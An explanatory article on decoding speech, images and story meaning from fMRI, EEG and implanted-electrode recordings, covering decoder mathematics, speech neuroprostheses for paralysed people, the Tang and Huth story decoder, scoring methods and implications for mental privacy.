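# Reconstructing speech, images and language from brain recordings, and what it means for freedom of thought

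## How does a decoder turn a brain recording into words or pictures?

A decoder is a statistical model that uses a recording of a person's brain activity to estimate what that person saw, heard, imagined or tried to say. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) traces brain decoding back to around 1990, when Bialek and colleagues used a simple linear filter to recover a changing stimulus from the firing of neurons. In the 2000s researchers turned to brain scans and trained software to distinguish a handful of object categories. Recognisable reconstructions of pictures followed in 2008, and from 2017 on much of the work used deep neural networks. Research on language has grown fast too. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists 920 reports and datasets, of which 511 date from 2024 to 2026.

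Lawyers and ethicists have taken an interest in these results because a machine that turned thoughts into text would expose what people have always been able to keep private. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) warn in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that claims about performance tend to be too optimistic, and that the technology has already begun to influence regulation. Judging those claims takes some knowledge of what a recording contains and what the software adds.

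### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes in active tissue a few seconds after the neurons there fire. The scanner covers the whole brain every second or two, recording one number for each voxel, a cube of tissue two or three millimetres wide. fMRI's timing is imprecise because the blood response to each word spreads over about ten seconds. A speaker says perhaps five words in two seconds, so a single measurement blends the responses to twenty words or more.

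Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltages that neural currents produce on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields of those currents. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. But each sensor receives a mixture of signals from a wide area, and working out where they came from requires a model of the head. EEG also picks up signals from face muscles and eye movements.

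Implanted electrodes avoid most of this blurring because they sit on or in the brain. Some lie on the surface of the cortex and record local voltages. Others are microelectrodes that penetrate the tissue and record neurons firing near their tips. Both kinds record only from the patch of brain next to them, and Yang and colleagues point out that sampling one region more densely can't make up for missing the region that does the relevant processing.

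The figures below come from particular set-ups that Yang and colleagues describe, and other machines of the same type differ.

| Method | What it measures | Time | Space | Where people can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | One scan every 2 s, plus a delay of seconds | 2.6 mm voxels, whole brain | In a hospital or laboratory scanner, lying still |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | 1 ms | 208 sensors; the source needs estimating | Usually in a magnetically shielded room |
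| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | About 1 ms | 128 electrodes, each receiving a broad mixture | Almost anywhere, including with sensors around the ear |
| Surface electrodes | Voltage on the cortex | Milliseconds | Contacts 1.33 mm apart, under the array only | After brain surgery |
| Microelectrodes | Firing of nearby neurons | Features every 10 ms | 256 electrodes in one area of motor cortex | After brain surgery |

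Near-infrared light and ultrasound can also measure blood flow. Ultrasound has mapped language areas in patients during surgery, but Yang and colleagues found no study that used it to recover the content of language.

### Heard, seen, attempted, imagined and silently spoken

What the person does during the recording matters as much as the instrument. Decoders are easiest to train on content that people hear or see, such as a story or photographs, because the experimenter has an exact copy of it and knows when each part was presented.

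Attempted speech is speech that a person tries to produce, whether or not any sound comes out. A paralysed person may make no usable sound, so the experimenter typically shows the sentence on a screen and has to work out when the person was attempting each word. Inner speech is saying words silently in the mind, without trying to speak. It includes different activities, such as imagining the movements of one's own mouth and imagining the sound of a voice. Imagined content is broader and includes pictures, tunes and stories that a person calls to mind.

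The brain activity behind these tasks partly overlaps. In motor-cortex recordings from four people that Yang and colleagues review, the same words produced related patterns whether the person tried to say them, heard them or said them silently, though the patterns were weaker for inner speech. A decoder built for one task may therefore work to some extent on another, but researchers have to test each case. In the usual experiment, a written prompt tells the person what to say silently, so the recording may also contain activity from reading the prompt. To show that a decoder recovers self-chosen words, researchers need to test it on words that the person picked freely and that the decoder could not have obtained in any other way.

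### From recording to embedding to output

Most current systems work in three steps. First, software cleans the recording and lines it up with the content, which for fMRI means allowing for the delay in the blood response. A learned mapping then converts the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that an artificial neural network uses to represent the content of a word, sentence or image. Finally, a generator turns the embedding into text, sound or images. Shirakawa and colleagues call the mapping a "translator" because, in their view, it converts a representation in the brain into one in a machine.

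A widely used embedding comes from CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with their captions. CLIP assigns similar numbers to a photograph of a dog on a beach and to the sentence "a dog on a beach". If the mapping from brain activity produces numbers close to those, an image generator can draw a dog on a beach. Most recent systems use a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step.

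Decoders for attempted speech often estimate the probability of each speech sound instead of an embedding, and a language model assembles the sounds into likely words. Others predict acoustic features and pass them to a speech synthesiser. In the best-known fMRI decoder for stories, a language model generates possible wordings, and the system predicts the brain response to each one and keeps those whose predicted responses match the scan.

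The mapping has to come from examples, and examples are scarce. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of fMRI to Image Reconstruction*, put the usual supply at tens of thousands of pairs of scan and image. Linear regression is the simplest way to use them. Write the recording as a list of numbers x and the embedding as a list y. The predicted embedding is Wx, where W is a table of weights, one for each combination of voxel and embedding entry. Training picks the W that minimises

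Σ ‖y − Wx‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples. The left-hand term measures the error. The right-hand term penalises large weights, and it matters because the weights far outnumber the examples: 15,000 voxels and an embedding of 768 numbers already call for 11.5 million of them. Without some such restraint the regression would fit the noise in the training scans.

Neuroscientists have another reason to like linear mappings. In *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) imagine a recording from the retina while someone looks at faces and houses. A powerful enough nonlinear classifier could tell the two apart, but that would not show that the retina represents faces and houses, because the classifier would have done processing that the brain does at later stages. The argument is sound for studying what a brain area represents, but it matters much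 less for privacy, where the question is only whether the information can be extracted. Linear regression also has a drawback, which Shirakawa and colleagues call "output dimension collapse". Its predictions are weighted sums of the embeddings in the training set, so if the training pictures fall into a few clusters, the output stays within the range those clusters span.

Contrastive training sets a different goal. It takes a batch of N recordings with their N matching pieces of content, converts every item to an embedding, and computes the similarity s(i, j) between recording i and content j. For each recording it then minimises

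−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates close rivals. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match among the N candidates. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. CLIP itself learned from images and captions in this way. The method needs large batches to show its advantages, as Guo and colleagues note, and with fMRI that is expensive. It also rewards only relative success. The right item has to beat its rivals in the batch, and if the rivals are all very different from it, a crude representation is enough.

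### What the brain supplies and what the prior supplies

Bayes' rule gives the clearest account of how a recording and a generator combine:

P(content | recording) ∝ P(recording | content) × P(content)

The left side is the probability of each possible content given the recording, which is what a decoder estimates. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". An encoding model supplies P(recording | content) by working in the opposite direction from a decoder, predicting the brain's response to given words or images. P(content) is the prior, the probability of the content before anyone looks at brain data, and a language or image model can supply it. Naselaris and colleagues describe the prior as "completely independent of brain activity".

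For fMRI the encoding part usually works as follows. Researchers describe each stimulus by a set of features f, fit linear weights H that predict every voxel from those features, and treat the remaining error as bell-shaped noise. That gives

P(r | f) ∝ exp[ −½ (r − Hᵀf)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − Hᵀf) ]

Here r is the measured pattern and Hᵀf is the predicted one. Σ is a table, not a sum, that describes how noisy each voxel is and which voxels' errors tend to occur together. The further the measurement is from the prediction, the less probable the content is, and noisy voxels count for less.

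The encoding model and the language model can favour different words. Suppose a listener hears "the nurse hid the letter", and the encoding model makes the recording three times as probable under that sentence as under "the nurse read the letter". Suppose also that the language model gives "read" ten times the probability of "hid". Multiplying the two gives odds of ten to three for "read", so the decoder produces a fluent sentence that is close to the truth but has the wrong verb, even though the recording favoured the right one. Three independent recordings of equal quality would favour "hid" by 27 to 1, enough to outweigh the language model's preference for "read".

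Many systems don't use the rule explicitly. A system that maps the recording to an embedding and then uses a diffusion model to produce a picture has no explicit P(content). But the diffusion model has learned what pictures look like from a vast number of them, and it fills in whatever the embedding doesn't specify. A realistic picture or a grammatical sentence is therefore poor evidence on its own that the detail in it came from the brain.

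### Classification, identification and reconstruction

Decoders perform three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, and press reports often fail to distinguish them. In classification, the decoder sorts a recording into one of a few categories it was trained on. Cox and Savoy did this in 2003 with pictures of birds, chairs, teapots and garden gnomes. In identification, also called retrieval, the decoder picks the right item from a list of candidates, all of which may be absent from its training data. In reconstruction, it has to produce the text, sound or image itself.

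*Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008) is the classic demonstration of identification. Two people looked at 1,750 photographs in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers fitted an encoding model to each voxel in the early visual areas. The model described which part of the picture, which edge orientations and which levels of detail the voxel responded to. The two people then saw 120 new photographs. For each scan, the software predicted the response to all 120 and chose the photograph whose prediction correlated best with the measured response. It chose correctly for 110 of the 120 photographs in one person (92%) and 86 in the other (72%), compared with 0.8% expected from guessing. With 1,000 pictures to choose from, accuracy for the first person fell only to 82%.

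Those figures come from averages over 13 viewings of each photograph. From a single viewing, the success rates were 51% and 32%, still far above chance. The decoded content was what the participants saw, and both participants co-authored the paper, so they were about as cooperative as an experimenter could hope for.

The correct photograph was always on the list, so the scan only had to contain enough information to separate it from 119 others. That information may still leave most of the photograph undetermined. The survey *Natural Image Reconstruction from fMRI using Deep Learning* (2021) gives this as a reason why accurate identification does not guarantee a proper reconstruction.

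Later the same year, Miyawaki, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity*, reconstructed images directly instead of choosing them from a list. Their images were grids of 10 by 10 patches, each either flickering or blank, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ different images, too many to show one person in a scanner. The researchers used 440 random patterns to train many small decoders, each of which estimated the contrast of an area one to four patches in size, and added the overlapping estimates together. The system then reconstructed letters and geometric shapes that were not in the training set. The correlation between the true and reconstructed images averaged 0.68 for one participant and 0.62 for the other.

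The result looks modest, but there is little doubt that it came from the brain recording. The system had no image prior, so nothing in it favoured letters over random speckle. Its only built-in restriction was the grid, which limited it to patterns of that size. Later systems use a strong prior as well as the recording, which makes their pictures far more impressive but harder to interpret.

### How researchers score the output

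A decoder's score has to be compared with chance level, the score that guessing would reach. When the decoder chooses among N equally likely candidates, chance level is 1/N, or 50% for two candidates. Free text and pictures have no fixed chance level, so researchers estimate one by feeding the decoder scrambled or mismatched recordings and scoring the output. When Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values within each voxel, which destroyed any link to the images, one well-known method still produced convincing pictures once they generated five and kept the best.

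For text the strictest common measure is the word error rate:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the true text

If the correct sentence is "I would like some water" and the output is "I would like some waiter", one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. The character error rate is calculated the same way, using characters instead of words. Here it is about 4%, because the output has one extra letter and the correct sentence has 23 characters, counting spaces. Either rate can exceed 100% when the output contains many extra words. Both rates suit attempted speech, where people want exactly their own words, but they are much less suitable for a decoder that aims at the gist of a story. For example, "please bring me a drink" would have a word error rate of 100% despite its similar meaning.

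Similarity scores computed from embeddings take meaning into account. A model converts the true and the decoded text into embeddings u and v, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), which reaches 1 when they point the same way. A variant, BERTScore, matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. Two unrelated English sentences can score well above zero, so a score is informative only relative to a scrambled baseline. These scores can also miss differences that matter to the speaker, such as a missing "not".

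Researchers often use similarity as an identification test, checking how often a decoded image is closer to the true image than to another image from the test set. Kamitani and colleagues caution that this pairwise score can be high even when a decoder captures only broad categories. For example, a decoder might recognise only which of ten equally common categories a picture belongs to. The comparison picture comes from a different category about nine times in ten, so the decoder gets those cases right and guesses half of the rest correctly, for a score of about 95%. If it had to find the correct picture among 120 spread evenly over the same ten categories, it would succeed one time in twelve.

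## How well can implanted electrodes turn brain signals into speech?

In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He has used an implant at home for nearly two years to talk with his family and keep a full-time job. The implant decodes his attempts to speak at an average of 56 words a minute, and no system using a brain scanner or scalp recordings comes close to its performance. The latest version gets more than 99% of the words right when he repeats sentences from a screen. When he chooses his own words, he rates slightly over half of his sentences as fully correct on the first try.

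Reports of "speech from brain signals" cover two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers record from auditory cortex while a person listens, and reconstruct the sound. In the other, they record from motor cortex while a person tries to talk, and work out the intended words. The man with ALS took part in the second kind, which has advanced much further.

### Reconstructing sound that a person heard

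Surgeons sometimes place a sheet of electrodes on the brain of a patient with epilepsy or a tumour, and some of these patients agree to listen to recordings while it is there. Pasley, David and colleagues (2012), in *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, played words or sentences to 15 of them. The aim was to recover the spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. At each electrode the researchers measured electrical power between 70 and 150 cycles per second, which rises when nearby neurons fire more. Then they used linear regression to predict the sound:

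Ŝ(t, f) = Σₙ Σ_τ g(τ, f, n) R(t − τ, n)

Here R is the activity at electrode n, τ runs over 100 time shifts of 10 ms each, and g holds the fitted weights. The energy in each of 32 frequency bands is a weighted sum of the activity recorded at all the electrodes over about a second.

The correlation between the true and predicted spectrograms averaged 0.28, and reached 0.43 in the four people with the most closely spaced electrodes. For one of those four, Pasley and colleagues compared each reconstruction with the spectrograms of 47 real and made-up words. The correct word typically ranked about twelfth after a single hearing, and about sixth when several hearings were averaged. The reconstructions were not clearly intelligible when played as audio. The linear model followed the slow rise and fall of syllables but lost fluctuations faster than about eight per second.

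Eleven years later, *Music can be reconstructed from human auditory cortex activity* (Bellier, Llorens and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Pink Floyd's "Another Brick in the Wall, Part 1". The recordings came from 29 epilepsy patients, and 347 of the electrodes responded to the song. Linear regression on all 347 explained about 33% of the variation in the spectrogram, and the result sounded muffled. A small neural network explained 43%, and its version was recognisable as the song, with some of the speech sounds in the vocals audible. When the researchers cut the song into five-second excerpts, the network's reconstruction matched the right excerpt in 36 of 38 cases.

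A reconstruction that pools electrodes from 29 patients is weak evidence of what can be decoded from one person's brain. But in one patient, 61 responsive electrodes spaced 3 mm apart were enough to reconstruct a recognisable song. Recordings from three others, with 10 to 23 electrodes each, produced only fragments, such as the syllables of "just a brick".

Neither study used a language model or a library of other music, so neither had a strong prior to fill in missing detail. But Bellier and colleagues trained their decoder on the rest of the same three-minute song, and one guitar pattern runs through almost all of it. The result therefore doesn't show that the decoder could reconstruct an unfamiliar tune. Both studies also recovered sound playing in the room, which is very different from recovering a thought.

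### How attempted speech becomes text

For someone who can no longer talk, the useful signals come from the part of motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. In the system that Card and colleagues built, 256 microelectrodes record these signals, and the decoder receives two numbers from each electrode every 20 ms, or 512 in total. The first is the number of times the voltage crossed a threshold, a sign that a nearby neuron produced a spike. The second is the power of the signal in the frequency range of such spikes.

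Every 80 ms, a neural network converts this stream into probabilities for 41 options: the 39 phonemes (basic speech sounds) of American English, silence, and a "blank" that means no new sound. Because the same 39 phonemes make up all 125,000 words in its vocabulary, the system can produce words that were never in its training data.

The training sentences come without timings for the individual sounds. Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, faced the same difficulty and used the same solution, a method from speech recognition called connectionist temporal classification. It adds up the probabilities of every possible timing:

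P(phonemes | recording) = Σ_π Π_t p_t(π_t)

Each π is one way of spreading the phonemes over the time steps, and p_t is the network's probability at step t. For the word "cat" (K, AE, T), "K K AE blank T" and "blank K AE T T" both count, because merging repeats and dropping blanks leaves K AE T. Training raises the total probability of the correct sentence, without anyone having to mark where the sounds start.

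A search program then looks for the sentence W with the highest score, which usually takes this form:

log P(phonemes of W | recording) + α log P(W)

The second term comes from a language model, and the constant α sets its weight. This is close to the Bayesian calculation in which "read" scored higher than "hid", so the same kind of mistake can happen here. In Card and colleagues' system, words appear on the screen as the man tries to say them. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the leading candidate sentences, and a speech synthesiser can read the top one aloud in a voice modelled on his own from before the illness. With the newest network, the system takes a median of 1.8 seconds to settle on the final sentence.

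### The first large vocabularies

In 2021 the first system to decode words from a person with a paralysed vocal tract had a vocabulary of 50 words and ran at about 15 words a minute. Two studies published on the same day in August 2023 far exceeded both figures. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) worked with a woman with ALS, known as T12, who could make sounds but not intelligible speech. Their system used microelectrodes in her motor cortex to decode 62 words a minute. The word error rate was 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with 125,000 words.

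Metzger and colleagues used a sheet of 253 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Their participant, a 47-year-old woman, had lost her speech to a stroke more than 18 years earlier. She normally selected letters with a head tracker, at up to 14 words a minute. With the implant, she reached a median of 78 words a minute from a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and the median word error rate was 25.5%.

T12's results allow a rough estimate of how much the language model contributed to accuracy. Before the language model made any corrections, the network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong in the large-vocabulary test and 21.4% in the 50-word test. Even so, the word error rate was less than half as high in the 50-word test, because the language model had so few words to choose from. When Willett and colleagues later ran the same large-vocabulary recordings through a better language model, the word error rate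 fell from 23.8% to 17.4%.

Both teams nevertheless stress how much of the decoded speech comes from the brain signals. Metzger and colleagues found that their network alone got 29.4% of phonemes wrong, against 18.5% for the full system with its language model, and they conclude that the network accounts for most of the accuracy. That is right for phonemes but less clear for words. If each phoneme has an 80% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a four-phoneme word comes out entirely correct only 41% of the time. The recording rules out nearly everything the person might have said, and the language model determines much of the choice among the remaining possibilities.

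The system's mistakes can be fluent sentences. When the woman tried to say "You have no right to keep us here", the output was "You have no right to be out here". A listener would have no reason to suspect an error. This is one reason for the question, discussed later, of who the author of such a sentence is.

Accuracy then improved quickly. The man with ALS, known as T15, received his implant in 2023, and Card's group at the University of California, Davis, published his first results in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024). On the first day of use, the system got 99.6% of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, it got 90.2% right with a 125,000-word vocabulary. With more training, accuracy stayed at 97.5% for more than eight months after surgery.

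Part of the gain probably came from having more electrodes in the right place. T15 has 256 in speech motor cortex, while only 128 of T12's were useful. Willett and colleagues had estimated that doubling the number would cut the word error rate by 43%, which would lower T12's 23.8% to about 14%. T15's rate is far lower, at 2.5%, so the language models, the training or differences between the two people must also explain much of the improvement.

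### Voices in real time

Text loses tone of voice, and a delay of several seconds makes it hard to interrupt or answer quickly. Metzger and colleagues had already produced audio as well as text. Their network predicted which of 100 short units of sound the woman was attempting, and a second model turned the units into a waveform. She could not provide examples of her own speech, so the training audio came from another speaker or a computer voice. A short recording from before her stroke was enough to make the output resemble her voice.

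That system processed a whole attempt to speak before it played any sound. Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, rebuilt it for the same participant to produce sound in 80 ms steps while she is still trying to speak. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain-to-Voice AI Streams Natural Speech for People with Paralysis*, streaming did not reduce accuracy, and the researchers tested the decoder on 26 words absent from its training data. Ellery, writing for the University of California, says expressive tone still needs work.

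T15's implant has produced speech with some expression. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), Wairagkar, Card and colleagues decoded voice features such as pitch directly from his 256 electrodes and passed them to a synthesiser, with a delay of around 10 ms. He could change his intonation and sing short melodies, according to their data release. Naddaf (2025) reports that the system could also detect which word he was stressing. The review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that it stayed largely quiet when he coughed or when others talked nearby.

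The near-instantaneous voice was often hard to understand. *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech*, a news article on the work, reports two listening tests. Listeners always matched the recording to the correct sentence when given six written options, but when they transcribed the speech without a list, the word error rate was 43.75%. T15's text decoder, using the same electrodes, had been getting about one word in forty wrong. Part of the difference is that a voice produced within milliseconds can't use later words to correct earlier ones, as the text decoder's language model can. The two systems also predict different things, and the listeners made mistakes of their own.

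Other groups are decoding gestures as well as speech. In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* (2026), a participant attempted ten phrases and ten gestures. The decoded phrases appeared as text, and the decoded gestures moved a full-body avatar.

### Nearly two years at home

Until 2024, a researcher had to be present whenever T15 used his implant. Once his carers could connect it themselves, his use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Card and colleagues report more than 3,800 hours of use and 183,060 sentences, or nearly two million words. The decoder keeps adjusting to slow changes in the signal, and he needs to repeat at most 20 practice sentences in the morning. At first he tried to produce sound when he spoke, and reached about 30 words a minute. He later switched to moving his face silently, which tired him less and raised his speed above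 50 words a minute.

He rated every sentence and was strict about it, so that "cat" for "cats" counted as wrong.

| T15's rating of his own sentences | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by him | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | about 8% |

These figures look poor beside 99.2%, the best word accuracy in the copying test. Part of the gap arises because a single wrong word makes a sentence imperfect. His sentences averaged about eleven words, so if errors were independent, 99.2% word accuracy would make about 92% of such sentences perfect. When he mouthed the words silently, as he came to do in daily life, word accuracy in the copying test was only 96.5%, which would make about 68% perfect. The observed 53.3% is lower still. Most of the sentences date from before the latest decoder, and Card and colleagues found that fatigue, speed,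 length and topic all affected accuracy. The language model probably also helps less with names and unusual phrases than with ordinary test sentences. Accuracy on prompted sentences therefore overstates how well the system performs in conversation.

T15 is one person, and his implant has drawbacks that would put many people off. Wires pass through his skin to a cart of computers, and a carer needs about 20 minutes a day to set up the system. The researchers save the data to train future decoders unless he turns on a "privacy mode".

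Studies of other people also provide evidence on durability. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* (2026) found that speech decoding from surface electrodes stayed steady as ALS advanced. The review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) describes a person with late-stage ALS who used a much simpler implant at home for around seven years, and another who controlled a computer with six spoken commands for three months without recalibration.

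Companies are now trying to remove the wires. In September 2026 the Texas firm Paradromics announced that the first recipient of its fully implanted device, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to produce speech and text in real time. She answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. This is a company's account of one person, and it is stronger evidence on whether a fully implanted device can work than on how accurate such devices will be.

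### Why attempted speech is easier to decode than free thought

Speaking requires precise instructions to a small set of muscles, and the brain still produces those instructions after paralysis. A simple classifier could tell apart 33 movements of the face and mouth with 92% accuracy from one second of activity in T12's motor cortex. Consonants formed in similar ways produced similar activity, and the pattern of similarities correlated at 0.61 with measurements of an able-bodied speaker's mouth. Any English sentence can be broken down into the same few dozen sounds, but nobody knows of a comparable set of units for thoughts.

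Willett and colleagues also placed electrodes in part of Broca's area, a region that textbooks associate with planning speech. The same classifier scored below 12% there on movements, phonemes and words. The region may still carry information about language, since the electrodes covered a tiny patch and the task was to produce single items on cue. But recording closer to the ideas behind speech, rather than the commands to the mouth, evidently doesn't easily improve decoding.

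Training data would also be harder to obtain. T12 attempted 10,850 sentences, and Metzger and colleagues' participant attempted 9,506 in under two weeks. Both women read each sentence from a screen and began on a signal, so the researchers knew what they were trying to say. At home, T15 supplies new examples by confirming which sentences the decoder got right. For a passing thought, researchers would have only the person's later report to train on, and the thought may never have been in words.

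Press coverage tends to blur the difference between thinking a sentence and trying to say it. Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* says that the user of the streaming voice hears a sentence "within a second of thinking it". In the demonstration, she was looking at a phrase on a screen and trying to say it. Cheol Jun Cho, one of the system's developers, explains in the same article that the decoding happens after a person has decided what to say. Inner speech does produce weaker activity in the same motor areas, but all the accuracy figures above for motor-cortex implants come from people who were trying to speak.

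## How does an fMRI decoder recover the meaning of a story?

In May 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turns fMRI scans into a running paraphrase of the story a person is hearing. It needs no surgery, and the listener only has to lie still and pay attention. The US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the work, gives an example in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

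The decoder got the topic right and conveyed that something hasn't happened yet, but it changed "I" to "she" and kept only one word of the original, "yet". Implants that decode attempted speech, by contrast, get most words right but occasionally produce a wrong one that changes the meaning. The difference comes from how Tang's decoder works.

### Learning how one brain responds to words

Researchers have to train the decoder separately for each person. According to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, three participants each spent 16 hours in the scanner over 15 sessions, listening to podcasts and radio programmes such as *The Moth Radio Hour*, in which people tell stories from their own lives. The scanner recorded one scan every two seconds, or nearly 29,000 per person. The participants were members of the lab, so they were probably more patient and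 attentive than most volunteers.

The researchers used these scans to fit an encoding model, which predicts how each voxel will respond to given words. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, a follow-up from the same lab, set out the mathematics. The software first runs the transcript through GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and takes an embedding for each word from one of the model's middle layers. These embeddings depend on context, so "bank" has different numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan". Linear regression then predicts the response of voxel v at scan t:

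r̂ᵥ(t) = Σ_d hᵥ,d · f(t − d)

Here f(t − d) is the embedding of the words heard d scans earlier, and hᵥ,d holds the fitted weights for that delay. Each delay has its own weights, so the regression can fit the rise and fall of the voxel's blood response to a word. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar models for nine people using four delays, which cover eight seconds.

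One reason to predict scans from words, rather than words from scans, is that each regression has fewer weights to fit. With embeddings of 768 numbers and four delays, predicting one voxel requires 3,072 weights, which are fitted to nearly 29,000 scans. Predicting one number in the embedding from the scans would require at least 10,000 weights, one per voxel.

The decoder uses only the 10,000 voxels that the encoding model predicts best. The noise table Σ in the Bayesian formula comes from the model's errors on stories that were not used to fit it.

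### Searching for a story that fits the scans

The decoder now has to find a story whose predicted scans match the real ones, but it can't try every possibility. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the system, reports a vocabulary of 4,668 words. That allows more than 10⁷³ sequences of twenty words.

Tang's team used beam search, which keeps a short list of partial transcripts and extends them a little at a time. The language model generates plausible next words for each transcript on the list. For each extended transcript, the encoding model predicts the scans that a listener would have produced. The program compares these predictions with the real scans and keeps the transcripts that fit best. It repeats this until the end of the recording.

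This invented example shows one decoding step, with three voxels instead of 10,000. The transcript so far ends with "he opened the", and the language model generates two possible next words, "door" (candidate A) and "letter" (candidate B).

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed response | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | |
| Predicted for A, "door" | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06 |
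| Predicted for B, "letter" | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.44 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 2.24 |

If the noise in each voxel is independent and has a variance of 1, the formula for bell-shaped noise gives

P(observed | A) / P(observed | B) = exp[−½ (0.06 − 2.24)] = exp(1.09) ≈ 3

The scan is about three times as likely if the person heard "door" than if they heard "letter". That is weak evidence, so a search that tracks several possible transcripts would keep "letter" for now. If the noise had half the standard deviation, the same predictions would make the scan about 78 times as likely with "door". A real decoder adds up evidence from thousands of voxels, but neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so the program has to allow for this to avoid counting the same evidence many times.

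The language model influences the output mainly by choosing the candidate words. A word it never proposes can't appear in the output, however well it would have fitted the scan. The choice among the proposed words depends mostly on how well each one fits the scan. In the earlier example of the nurse and the letter, "hid" would have a good chance of beating "read" in this kind of search if the model proposed it.

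### Why a slow signal is enough

Each scan blends about twenty words, and a huge number of word sequences could have produced it, so the separate words can't feasibly be worked out from the scan directly. Tang's decoder instead takes a candidate passage, predicts the scan it would produce by blending the words as the blood response would, and compares that prediction with the actual scan. The language model supplies grammar and a plausible word order, which would be very hard to get from the scan alone.

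The delay in the blood response is less of a problem because the decoder keeps a list of candidate transcripts. Evidence about a word keeps arriving for several scans after the person hears it. By then the search has moved on by a dozen words or more, but the list still holds transcripts with different choices at that point, and the decoder can use later scans to eliminate the wrong ones. It can still drop the correct transcript if that transcript fits the scans badly for a few seconds.

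This method produces a paraphrase because the encoding model predicts similar scans for wordings with similar embeddings, such as "I don't have my license" and "she hasn't learned to drive." When the predicted scans are nearly the same, the recording gives the decoder almost no way to tell which wording was in the story.

### Heard stories and silent films

Tang's team tested the decoder on stories kept out of its training. According to Scientific American, its output was closer to the true meaning than chance at 72 to 82% of time points. A passage counts as a success if it resembles the original more than guessing would predict, even if much of it is wrong, so these percentages are not the share of the story that the decoder got right.

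In a longer example, the participant heard a narrator get up from an air mattress and press their face to the bedroom window, expecting to see eyes staring back but finding only darkness. In the decoded version, the narrator walks up to the window, opens it, stands on tiptoe and sees nothing. The decoder kept the window and the empty view, lost the mattress and the eyes, and added the tiptoeing. A reader comparing the two versions would recognise the same scene, but couldn't tell from the decoded one alone which details to believe.

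The decoder has trouble with pronouns and can't recover the names of people and places. Names are probably hard because each one is rare in the training stories and the language model rarely proposes it. This limit is important for privacy. If a listener hears that a particular colleague is getting divorced, the decoder might produce a transcript about a marriage ending that doesn't identify the colleague.

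The team also ran the decoder on separate parts of the brain. NIH reports that, by most measures, the decoder did much better than chance using any one of three language-related regions. Using only the prefrontal region, or only a region where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet, it recovered most of the word sequences it had found using the whole brain. The brain apparently represents a story's content in several places at once, so a decoder could still work with a scan that covered only some of them.

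The participants then watched short animated films with no sound. Although the decoder had been trained only on speech, it produced rough descriptions of what happened on the screen, less accurately than for spoken stories. Huth found this more surprising than the team's results with imagined stories, and told reporters, "I think we are decoding something that is deeper than language". That may be right, since a voxel that responds to the idea of someone falling could respond to both the words and the sight. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the viewers were describing the films to themselves in words.

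### Nearly every word wrong

In a short note on the study, Matuschak (2023) gives the decoder's word error rate as 92 to 94%. The rate for the driving example is even higher, at 129%, although the two sentences are about much the same thing. Only "yet" matches, so turning the ten decoded words into the seven true ones takes nine edits (six substitutions and three deletions).

A decoded story that captures the gist in different words would score as badly on word-for-word accuracy as an unrelated story, so researchers need to score similarity in meaning to tell them apart.

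Antonello and colleagues computed BERTScore for each 20-second window of a test story and averaged the results. As a baseline, they also scored text that GPT-1 generated without any brain data. With the original GPT-1 setup, the decoder's average over three people was 16 standard deviations above the baseline.

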